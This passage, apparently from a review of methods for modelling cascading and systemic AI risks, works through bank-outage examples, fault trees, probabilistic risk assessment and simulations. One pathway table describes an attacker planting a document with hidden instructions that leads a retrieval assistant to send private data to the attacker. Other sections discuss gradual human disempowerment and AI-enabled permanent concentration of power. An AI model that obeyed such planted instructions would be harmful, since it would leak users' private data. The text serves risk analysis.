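Using one system to correct another may only move the problem. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Households can buy food again, but they now depend on the state for income, and the state gets its revenue from a few companies instead of millions of workers. Because the state no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income from sources such as oil and tend to respond less to their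 citizens.

Finally, the same incentives affect every system at once, so no system remains unaffected and able to correct the others. Companies adopt AI to compete with each other, governments do the same, and individuals use it because it is convenient.

Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues also underestimate resistance, because they assume a state with AI-powered security forces could prevent a revolt. Their explanation is therefore more convincing for a late stage, when AI already does most of the work and policing. Before then, people can still strike, vote and protest, and a government still needs taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI companies can use their growing wealth to weaken opposition long before then.

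Resistance to AI could also create a crisis. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that is caused by the expectation of advanced AI and could happen before such AI exists. People who expect AI to take their livelihoods might start a serious political conflict, just as frightened customers can ruin a sound bank. The conflict could slow the spread of AI but leave society less able to deal with its other problems.

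Whether adaptation works depends heavily on timing. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy all developed standards and institutions to manage their hazards, which is a good reason to doubt predictions of catastrophe. But institutions can still fall behind if they improve too slowly. If Eastwater had all three AI-related problems, its council could recover from the storm by immediately raising its capacity from 10 to 11 incidents a week. If it waited half a year, it would need a capacity of at least 16, because the backlog would be causing 7 new incidents a week.

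### From widespread disruption to permanent catastrophe

A polycrisis could do enormous harm without being existential. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe, but the survivors might still rebuild.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the loss of human influence over the future. Showing that a disruption could spread around the world doesn't establish any of them. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why no group would survive, and anyone predicting irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never regain the knowledge and organisation they need to rebuild. Even a failure to rebuild within a century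 wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible.

They express the difference with an equation:

*P*(existential outcome) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe means one on the scale of a whole civilisation, and *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if it happens. If the probability of a catastrophe is 10% and *Q* is 95%, catastrophe contributes 10% × 5% = 0.5% to the probability of an existential outcome. If *Q* is 50%, the contribution rises to 5%. Models of cascading failure can help to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but they are of little help in estimating *Q*.

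The last term covers outcomes such as gradual disempowerment, which may happen without any disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups it with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk in a single pathway. Separating them seems more useful, because Kasirzadeh's collapse requires a shock and failing institutions, while people could lose their influence even in a rich society where every service works. Spare generators and emergency plans would help against such a collapse but do little to preserve people's influence.

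Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the world is now much more tightly connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. These connections are a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than in the past, but not to expect it to be permanent. The pandemic reached almost every country, and economic activity later resumed. Connections can also help recovery, because regions that still function can send supplies to those that don't.

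Arnscheidt and colleagues consider it unclear whether the world could recover from a global collapse, but they mention a better reason to worry that a collapse would be permanent. Societies that adopt complex technology often lose the equipment and knowledge behind older methods. Most people now depend on industrial fertiliser, machinery and high-yield crops for their food. Survivors who lost these might be unable to return to farming methods that few people remember. Recovery would then be slower and many people would die, but people could still relearn the methods.

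Bales's argument avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require civilisation to collapse. A dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone could be orderly and productive, but it would be a catastrophe because it would never end. His argument therefore depends most on the claim that concentrated power, or control by AI systems, would last indefinitely. If that claim is wrong, people could eventually recover from the terrible period that even severe interactions between harms might cause.

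Past dictatorships have fallen when soldiers refused to obey, when members of the ruling group turned on one another, or when other countries defeated them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated armies and police could remove the need for obedient soldiers. Automation would not necessarily end rivalry within the ruling group or between countries. Bales says that concentrated power might last a long time, which is easier to defend than the claim that it would last forever.

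## Mapping the pathways: from lists of harms to causal diagrams

Kasirzadeh and Bales describe their pathways in prose, where a reader can easily overlook a missing step. Someone who draws a pathway as a diagram has to decide what goes in each box, which way each arrow points and what evidence supports that link. Engineers and planners have several methods for drawing such diagrams, and researchers have adapted some of them to AI.

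### Why a list of harms is not a map

Uuk and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, collected the large-scale harms that academic writers expect from AI. Three researchers screened 1,452 titles and abstracts, kept 86 documents, and drew 13 categories of systemic risk from them: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They followed the European Union's AI Act, which uses "systemic risk" for large-scale threats to a whole society or economy, so the list can include harms that don't spread from one system to another.

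A separate list contains 50 sources of risk, such as the dominance of a few AI models and the speed at which AI operates, but nothing links the two lists. Some entries include a result, for example that automating jobs can lead to inequality, but leave out the steps in between, how long they take and what might interrupt them. The categories also differ in kind. A governance failure is usually a step towards another harm, while "irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts. Uuk and colleagues call the taxonomy a first version and did not assess whether any of the risks was plausible.

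Longer lists have the same limitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 272 experts' ratings of 24 categories of risk and notes that some categories overlap or interact. Separate ratings can't show how much of one harm results from another.

A taxonomy is still useful as a checklist of end points. An analyst who has traced a bank outage as far as the economy can ask whether it also reaches the other 12 categories. Under "information", customers might mistake the outage for a sign that the bank is failing. Under "discrimination", people with no savings and no second account would suffer most. Each answer suggests a new branch, which needs its own evidence.

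The next table compares five methods for drawing the branches.

| Method | Starts from | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | Quantities that change over time | Interviews, records and research on how each quantity affects the others | A diagram of the feedback loops |
| Fault tree | One harm | Designs and records of past failures | The smallest combinations of failures that cause the harm |
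| Event tree | One initial failure | The safeguards, in the order in which they act | Each possible sequence of events and its outcome |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses to avoid | The people, software and procedures that control the system | Unsafe control actions and reasons they might occur |
| Cross-impact analysis | A list of possible developments | Experts' judgements about every pair | A table of how each development alters the others |

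### Causal loop diagrams

In a causal loop diagram, a plus sign on an arrow means a rise in the first quantity makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means it makes the second lower. The diagrams come from system dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the 1950s. Rocha, Peterson and colleagues drew on such diagrams when they compared 30 types of ecological collapse.

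Suppose the technicians at Eastwater's bank both test new patches and repair outages. More testing leads to fewer outages (minus), more outages lead to more repair work (plus), and more repair work leaves less time for testing (minus). If testing falls for any reason, outages rise, repairs take more time, and testing falls further, which makes this an amplifying loop. An analyst can classify any loop by counting its minus signs. If the number is even, as it is here, the reversals cancel out and the loop amplifies the initial change. If the number is odd, the loop reverses the change and so dampens it.

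The bank might also respond to outages by hiring more testers. More outages lead to more hiring (plus), more hiring leads to more testing (plus), and more testing leads to fewer outages (minus). This loop has one minus sign, so it is dampening. Recruitment takes months, and the analyst marks this delay with two short strokes across the arrow. Until the new staff arrive, only the amplifying loop operates.

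The diagram doesn't show how strong either loop is. As in the branching model, the losses level off if each lost hour of testing creates less than an hour of extra repair work for the technicians, and keep growing if it creates more. The diagram has the same boxes, arrows and signs in both cases. It is also easy to add plausible arrows until everything affects everything else, at which point the diagram no longer rules anything out.

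### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backward from a harm to its possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at nuclear power stations.

Suppose the harm is that an Eastwater household can't buy food today. This happens if its bank card doesn't work *and* it can't get cash. The card doesn't work if the phone network is down, *or* if the bank's main server and backup server have both stopped. The household can't get cash if it has none at home *and* the cash machine is out of service, because the machine is empty *or* because the phone network is down. Working through each "and" and "or" leaves two minimal combinations of failures, which engineers call minimal cut sets:

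- The phone network is down, and the household has no cash at home.
- Both servers have stopped, the cash machine is empty, and the household has no cash at home.

The bank card and the cash machine both need the phone network, so the household's two ways to pay are not as independent as they seemed. A good fault tree shows this kind of hidden dependency.

However, the tree shows only what somebody has put into it. This one treats the failures of the two servers as separate. If one defective patch can stop both, the second combination needs three events instead of four, but the analyst will see this only after adding the patch to the tree. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical methods assume engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. That is harder for a language model, which can do many different things and whose errors may be hidden in plausible answers.

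An event tree works forward from an initial failure, such as a defective patch arriving at the bank. Each safeguard adds a branch.

1. Does a trial on a few machines expose the fault? If so, there is no outage.
2. If not, can the technicians remove the patch within an hour? If so, the outage is short.
3. If not, can shops accept cards offline and collect the money later? If so, customers hardly notice. If not, payments stop.

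The typical mistake in drawing this tree is to leave out a branch or put the safeguards in the wrong order. For example, trying to remove the patch might damage the server, and the tree has no branch for that. Its branches also never return to an earlier point, so the tree can't show that repairing this outage will leave less time to test the next patch. Jackson and colleagues note a similar limit in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of conditional probabilities whose arrows cannot form a loop. An analyst can get around this by drawing a new copy of each box for every week or month, but the diagram soon becomes very large.

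### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe decisions and commands, including those that occur when every component works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it partly in response to accidents like the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander's legs, sensors and software all worked as specified, but the software most likely registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as contact with the ground and switched off the engines too early.

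The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. At Eastwater's bank, a manager approves patches, technicians install them, and test reports and alarms go back to the manager. The analyst then checks each control action for four ways it could be unsafe.

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the action "approve a patch" |
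|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The manager holds back a patch while attackers are exploiting the flaw |
| The controller takes it when it is unsafe | The manager approves a patch that disables a program the payment system needs |
| The timing or order is wrong | The manager approves a patch before the technicians have saved a backup |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The manager halts an installation halfway, leaving the servers with different versions |

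Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why a sensible manager might do these things. For example, the screen might show how serious the flaw is but not which other programs the patch affects. Amit Shah gave this explanation for the patching failures of 2026. A fault tree containing only server failures would not have included this cause. The remedy would be to change what the approver can see.

The analysis produces a long list without ranking the items by likelihood, and it depends heavily on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. It also needs a controller, such as the person who approves patches at the bank. Nobody is in charge of how a whole town reacts to an outage, so the method becomes less useful as a harm moves further into society.

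### Asking experts about every pair

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, can include developments that nobody controls. Experts estimate how likely each development is, then how much it would raise or lower the likelihood of each of the others if it happened. The result shows which developments drive many others and which are mostly driven by others.

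The number of questions grows quickly with the number of developments. For *n* developments there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, because the effect of an outage on trust differs from the effect of trust on outages. The 13 categories of Uuk and colleagues would need 156 judgements, and the 24 categories in the survey of experts would need 552. With so many questions, experts may tire and start to answer carelessly.

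Their answers can also contradict one another. Suppose they give a long bank outage a 20% chance this year and widespread household hardship a 10% chance, and say that an outage would raise the chance of hardship to 60%. The chance of both happening would then be 20% × 60% = 12%, which is more than the 10% they gave for hardship from all causes. An analyst can find this kind of mistake with arithmetic, but estimates that are consistent with one another can still be wrong.

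Questions about pairs can also miss effects that need three conditions. A payment outage, an empty cash machine and a lack of cash at home may each do little harm alone, but together they leave a household unable to buy food. The answers also depend on which experts are asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did, and warns that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

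### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the non-profit Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment combine several of these techniques in one procedure for assessing an AI system. They also offer a spreadsheet workbook that takes assessors through the steps.

#### The hazard index

Assessors can't list every harm an AI system might cause, so they sample the possibilities with an index that has four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about a field, such as cybersecurity. Affordances are what its surroundings allow, such as access to the internet. Impact domains are where harm occurs, whether to individuals, society or the biosphere. The index has five levels, from broadest to most specific: categories, groups, single aspects,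 clusters of hazards and individual hazards. The lowest levels contain only examples, and assessors add their own.

For each entry, assessors imagine that this aspect alone rises to the highest plausible level for the system, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from success as well as failure. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws could overwhelm the people who fix them, and a model that writes bad patches could break the software. Assessors can also examine pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together.

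#### The six elements of a pathway

Each hazard then becomes a risk pathway with six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate them with an AI assistant that looks up answers in a library of documents.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its library |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker can plant a document with hidden instructions |
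| Intermediate step | The assistant takes in the document |
| Propagation operator | The assistant retrieves the false material during a routine task and acts on it |
| Hazard close to the harm | The assistant sends private data to the attacker |
| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security |

A propagation operator is a mechanism that carries a risk from one step to the next or makes it larger. The paper lists 26. For example, "accumulation" means that small harms add up, and "correlation" means that many copies of a system make related decisions. Assessors can use the list to look for effects that tests of a single copy would miss, but it isn't evidence that any of these effects will occur.

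Assessors trace pathways forward from the AI system, as in an event tree, and backward from a harm, as in a fault tree. The backward search from mass manipulation, for instance, leads to a system that can model human psychology, which requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. If the two searches don't meet, either the assessor has overlooked a step or the AI system can't cause that harm.

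#### Bands and the report card

Assessors estimate the severity and likelihood of each scenario in broad bands because nobody knows enough to justify precise figures. The six severity levels range from at least one death or $10 million in damage to at least 500 million deaths. Most of the nine likelihood levels cover a factor of ten, starting with odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10, but the scale has a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. To estimate the likelihood of a whole pathway, assessors multiply the conditional probabilities of its steps.

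A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The conversion is so coarse that a 1-in-50 chance of one death and a 1-in-20,000 chance of three million deaths are both level 4, although the expected number of deaths is 7,500 times as high in the second case.

The report card gives the highest risk level found for each group of aspects and for the system as a whole. It can also group the results under six kinds of breakdown, including critical infrastructure failure and economic collapse. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that still seems well justified.

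Using the highest level as the overall score prevents mild scenarios from hiding a severe one, but it gives a system with one level-7 scenario the same score as a system with thirty, though a separate table gives the number of scenarios. Assessors also score each pathway individually, which is a bigger problem for studying cascades. Two pathways that both pass through an outage at Eastwater's bank would appear as two entries, with nothing to show that preventing the outage would block both. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and suggest network models as future work.

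#### Has anyone tested it?

Experts from established fields of risk assessment reviewed the method during its development. They liked that it breaks scenarios into steps, records uncertainty and works in both directions, and they asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. These are opinions about the design, and the paper reports no experiment in which separate teams assessed the same AI system and compared their report cards. It also acknowledges that the risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible.

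The workbook was in initial user testing, and worked case studies were still to come. The project's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, describes the version released in November 2024 as an alpha. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto co-wrote that paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists probabilistic risk assessment in a table of example methods without endorsing it, and describes risk management for general-purpose AI as nascent.

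### Seven dimensions and a pathway

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates the description of a risk, which covers seven questions, from the diagram of its pathway.

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to do harm? |
| Competency | Does the harm come from what AI does well or from what it does badly? |
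| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause it? |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? |
| Linearity | Does it follow a simple chain, or are there feedback loops and cascades? |
| Reach | Does it affect only those involved, or outsiders too? |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect? |

Based on the answers, Chin suggests general remedies, including traditional risk management for linear risks and techniques such as STPA for non-linear ones. The paper applies the seven questions to six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict.

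The pathway for gradual loss of control begins with AI that can do many kinds of work. Organisations adopt it widely, and it displaces people from jobs that pay a living wage, so they can no longer afford basic necessities. The final harm is a loss of human autonomy. Chin observes that hardly anyone wants to prevent the first step, because capable AI is useful, so most remedies have to come later, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

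These steps run in one direction, although Chin classes the risk as non-linear. Citrini's story of job losses has an arrow that Chin's account lacks, from falling household spending back to further automation. Chin compares the risk to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. The crash fits the early part of the pathway, because automated trading had spread for years before it failed suddenly, but the pathway ends in a lasting loss and the market recovered quickly.

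Chin reports no trial of the method, and the ratings in the paper can be unstable. In the discussion of gradual loss of control, Chin rates both competency and order as variable, but the summary table lists the same risk as competent and first-order. Chin also writes that cyberattacks mainly affect those directly involved, yet includes disrupted supply chains and international conflict among the consequences. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, that each risk has only one scenario and that the pathways have no probabilities.

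### From software flaws to household hardship

The outages of November 2026, which some officials and experts blamed on rushed patches, suggest a pathway missing from the diagrams in these papers. Its eight boxes are AI-found software flaws, patches to install, the testing each patch gets, bank outages, interrupted payments, businesses short of cash, household hardship, and caution about new patches.

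In the table, "documented" means people have observed the step in a real event, whether or not AI was involved. "Modelled" means the step follows from a mathematical model. "Conjectured" means the step is plausible but rests on reasoning or second-hand reports.

| Arrow | Sign | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-found flaws → patches to install | + | Documented | The growth of Microsoft's monthly updates, and Bank of America's extra contractors for flaws that Mythos had exposed |
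| Patches to install → testing per patch | − | Conjectured | Officials and security experts say that companies are rushing |
| Testing per patch → bank outages | − | Documented | CrowdStrike's inadequately tested update of 2024 |
| Bank outages → interrupted payments | + | Documented | The failure at the British banking group RBS in 2012 |
| Interrupted payments → household hardship | + | Documented | The same failure |
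| Interrupted payments → businesses short of cash | + | Modelled | Eisenberg and Noe's calculation of how one debtor's shortfall reduces what others can pay |
| Businesses short of cash → household hardship | + | Conjectured | Businesses might pay wages late or dismiss staff |
| Bank outages → caution about new patches | + | Documented | CrowdStrike promised to release updates in stages |
| Caution about new patches → testing per patch | + | Conjectured | Cautious managers would probably allow more time |

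The RBS failure began with a problem in a software upgrade and affected more than 6.5 million customers in Britain. Some customers could not make mortgage payments on time, others were stranded abroad without cash, and some employers could not pay wages. The failure is evidence for two arrows in the middle of the map, but it involved neither AI nor a surge of patches.

Testing, outages and caution form a dampening loop with one minus sign. The loop works with a delay, so Microsoft's next monthly batch of patches may arrive before a bank has changed its procedures. Caution also gives attackers more time, because a flaw stays open while technicians test the patch. The map leaves this out, but adding a ninth box for attacks would create a second, amplifying route from caution to bank outages.

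Five of the nine arrows have documented examples, but these come from different companies and years, and nobody has traced a single case all the way from an AI-found flaw to a household that couldn't pay its bills. The arrows also don't show how large each effect would be. A payment outage lasting an hour is a nuisance to almost everyone, but one lasting a week could exhaust the cash of many households and small shops.

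Records of AI accidents are unlikely to fill these gaps. For *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. She traces a "chain of harm" from the use of an AI system to the result, and counts a case only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. In this pathway, the AI correctly finds a real flaw and the harm comes several human decisions later, so the case might never enter the database. Hoffmann also notes that such databases miss gradual and diffuse harms.

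Banks' own maintenance records would be more useful. They should show how long technicians tested each patch, when the patch went in and whether an outage followed. If testing time has fallen as the number of patches has risen, that would document the second arrow. If it has not, the surge in AI-found flaws may still cause outages, for instance because more patches mean more chances for one to fail, but the map would need a different arrow.

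## Putting numbers on a pathway: probabilities and simulations

An analyst can turn a map into an estimate by giving each arrow a probability and multiplying the probabilities along the pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues do this with broad likelihood bands, while other researchers use precise figures or computer simulations. With any of these methods, an analyst can easily make the mistake of treating the steps as independent when the same conditions affect several of them.

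### Four links and a shared stress

Suppose a defective patch arrives at Eastwater's bank. The town's shops lose card payments for a day if four things happen: the patch passes its tests, it stops both of the bank's servers, the technicians need more than a day to restore them, and the shops' offline card system fails too. In this invented example, each has a probability of 0.3. If they are independent, the probability that all four happen is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%.

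Now suppose that urgent patches pour in during one-tenth of the year. In these surges, technicians test each patch less, update both servers at once and have other repairs waiting. The company behind the offline card system is also rushing out patches of its own. Each step's probability rises to 0.6, so it must be about 0.267 at other times for the average to stay at 0.3. The probability of all four steps becomes

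0.1 × 0.6⁴ + 0.9 × 0.267⁴ ≈ 0.0175

or 1.75%, more than twice the first answer.

Testing each step separately, at times spread evenly over the year, would give an average of 30% in both cases. These averages don't show the danger, because a surge doubles all four probabilities at once, which multiplies their product by 16. In ordinary times the product is only 38% lower than before, so surges account for about 74% of the risk although they cover 10% of the year.

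After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported that most current AI risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Estimating every correlation separately soon becomes impractical because the number of pairs grows quickly, as it does in cross-impact analysis.

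### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. Each box has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. In the bank's network, a box for patch surges has arrows to the four steps. The surge box needs one number (10%), and each step needs two (60% in a surge and 26.7% otherwise).

When the analyst enters an observation, software recalculates the probabilities in the other boxes. The table shows how they change as the analyst learns that each step in turn has occurred.

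| Steps that have occurred | Probability of a surge | Probability that the next step follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| One | 20% | 33% |
| Two | 36% | 39% |
| Three | 56% | 45% |
| All four | 74% | – |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 1.75% again, apart from rounding. The figures rise at every step even though the network has no arrow from one step to the next. In Dobson's data on power-line outages, later stages were also more likely to continue than earlier ones. A hidden shared stress, such as a storm, could produce that pattern even if no outage weakened the grid.

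The tables grow quickly as causes are added. A box with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. The arrows also can't form a loop, so the method suits cascades that run one way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites the method's use for domino effects in industrial plants, where a small failure in one unit can lead to a major disaster.

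#### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine Bayesian networks built in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. They model scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each network estimates the expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The probability of success depends on a chain of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

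The researchers first estimated each quantity for attackers without useful AI, using sources such as police figures and security companies' reports. They then estimated how it would change if attackers had AI that could complete tasks of a given difficulty on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a test that uses 40 real software flaws. The AI's ability is a shared cause, like the patch surge, because a better model can change several steps at once.

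Experts estimated each step's probability assuming the previous step had succeeded. This is correct if a step can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, but the expert must account for everything those successes imply, for instance that the target is probably badly defended. In the bank example, an expert who considered only the most recent success would put each later step at 33%, making the overall probability 1.1%, still well below 1.75%.

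In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss, most of all for phishing. AI that could complete every task on the tests raised losses further. The expected loss fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to their method. The original estimates allowed for a few very large losses, while the estimates with AI often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average.

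The networks cover only economic harm, although attacks on infrastructure can also kill people. They leave out any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the October 2025 results are already out of date.

### Filling the gaps with expert judgement

Researchers can't get most of these numbers from records, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Instead, researchers ask experts to estimate them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for nuclear power plants, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

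Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, using a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each quantity, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again on their own. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, a full set was 50 estimates per round.

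A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. It fitted a curve to each expert's range, then repeatedly drew one value for each quantity and calculated the yearly loss. Each draw used a single expert's answers, so a pessimist's high estimates stayed together. Treating the quantities as independent would have understated the chance of a very large loss.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have given wider ranges, and Murray and colleagues measured how closely distance from the average correlated with the width of the range. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. It measures consistency with the group, and the whole group may be wrong.

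Researchers need questions with known answers to score experts' accuracy. Cooke's method, an established technique, mixes such questions with the unknown ones. Suppose each of the bank's engineers gives a range for the length of each of 20 past outages, and is 90% sure of each range. About 18 of the true values should fall inside. An engineer who captures only 11 is overconfident. Because an engineer could capture all 20 by giving very wide ranges, the method also rewards narrow ones, and it gives more weight to experts who do well on both counts. Good scores on past outages don't guarantee good judgement about AI that nobody has built yet.

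Records can replace expert judgement as they accumulate. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of data, whose size depends on the expert's confidence. If an engineer believes that 20% of defective patches pass their tests, and is as confident as if she had seen ten defective patches tested, her estimate counts as two passes out of ten. If records then show six passes out of 20, the combined estimate is 8/30, or 27%.

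Murray and colleagues couldn't run the full procedure with their experts for all nine scenarios, so the experts estimated one and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using five invented personas, estimated the other eight. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because the AI estimating the danger belongs to the same class of systems as the AI being assessed.

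### Stocks, flows and delays

A system dynamics model suits harms that build up over months and feed back on themselves, which are awkward to represent in a Bayesian network. It turns a causal loop diagram into stocks, which are amounts that grow or shrink, and flows, which are the rates at which those amounts change. In Eastwater's lake, phosphorus is the stock. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) describes a textbook case, an epidemic with three stocks (people who can catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered) and two flows (infection and recovery).

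A computer recalculates every stock after each short interval, so the model can easily include loops and delays. Suppose the bank can test 100 patches a week and the number arriving rises to 120. The manager starts hiring more testers at once, but recruiting and training them takes ten weeks, and by then 200 patches are waiting. The new staff raise capacity to 130 a week, which reduces the backlog by only ten a week. Clearing it takes another 20 weeks, so the ten-week delay leaves the bank exposed for 30 weeks in total.

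Özgün, McConnell and colleagues apply the method to data centres in *Feeding the Machine*, with loops that link better chips, falling costs and limits on the power grid. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* describes a similar model in En-ROADS, a public climate simulator. The model has three amplifying loops and two dampening ones, and users can change its assumptions.

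Economists apply the same bookkeeping to money in stock-flow-consistent models, where every payment one party makes is received by another. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) built such a model with many individual households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. He took values from earlier research, for example on how much returns on wealth vary between households, and ran the model 10 to 12 times with different random draws.

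In one experiment, automation displaced workers, and part of the loss appeared as unemployment instead of lower pay for everyone. Unemployment settled at 10–20% when new tasks replaced much of the lost work and a moderate share of the loss fell on employment. It rose towards half the workforce when no new tasks appeared and a large share of the loss fell on employment.

However, Wossnig's model can't test Citrini's story of a crash, because it assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, with investment making up for any drop in household spending. Citrini's loop is driven by lost wages reducing total sales, which can't happen in this model.

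### Simulating many actors

In an agent-based simulation, the analyst writes rules for individual people or companies and lets them interact. This is useful when differences between them matter, as in a queue outside a bank. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a job market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people.

In each round, some jobs end, and firms add or cut positions depending on what they expect to earn. People find vacancies slowly, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. They then dismiss a worker if replacing them with an available AI system would save more over 12 rounds than the dismissal costs.

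Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without, using the same random draws for both so that any difference between them came from AI. When an AI system cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.6). The table shows how this result changed with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
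| AI costs 70% of a human wage | 4.1 |
| AI costs the same as a person | 9.2 |
| AI costs 70%, and lower prices raise sales only a little | 7.2 |
| AI costs 70%, and lower prices raise sales a lot | 0.3 |
| AI costs 70%, and firms can't change their number of positions | 23.7 |

Expensive AI did more harm than cheap AI because cheap AI led firms to expand and hire people for some of the new jobs. When AI cost as much as a person, firms laid nobody off but still filled many vacancies with AI.

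The confidence interval covers only chance variation between runs. If a rule is wrong, more runs will only narrow the interval around a wrong answer. Fofanah calls the parameters stylised and gives no estimates for real markets. That caution is wise, since about 32% of the simulated workforce is unemployed after AI arrives. Wages are fixed, and customers' demand doesn't fall when people lose their jobs, so this model leaves out Citrini's loop as well.

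Data can replace some of the guesses. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate a range of plausible values for a simulation's parameters, and applies the method to a model of US jobs in which automation affects 464 occupations.

Agents can also affect one another through a shared stock, such as trust. In *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (2026), each simulated person divides their attention between credible and false stories. Their combined choices raise or lower a shared level of trust, which then influences what each person pays attention to next. Researchers could use a model like this to explore the conjectured pathway from false reports to weaker cooperation, but they would need measurements of real people to learn how strong it is.

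Some researchers replace the written rules with language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, describes a model that simulates labour force participation in New York City using 8.4 million agents. Researchers checked the model's totals against census and labour statistics. *Position* recommends such simulations mainly for generating and testing hypotheses.

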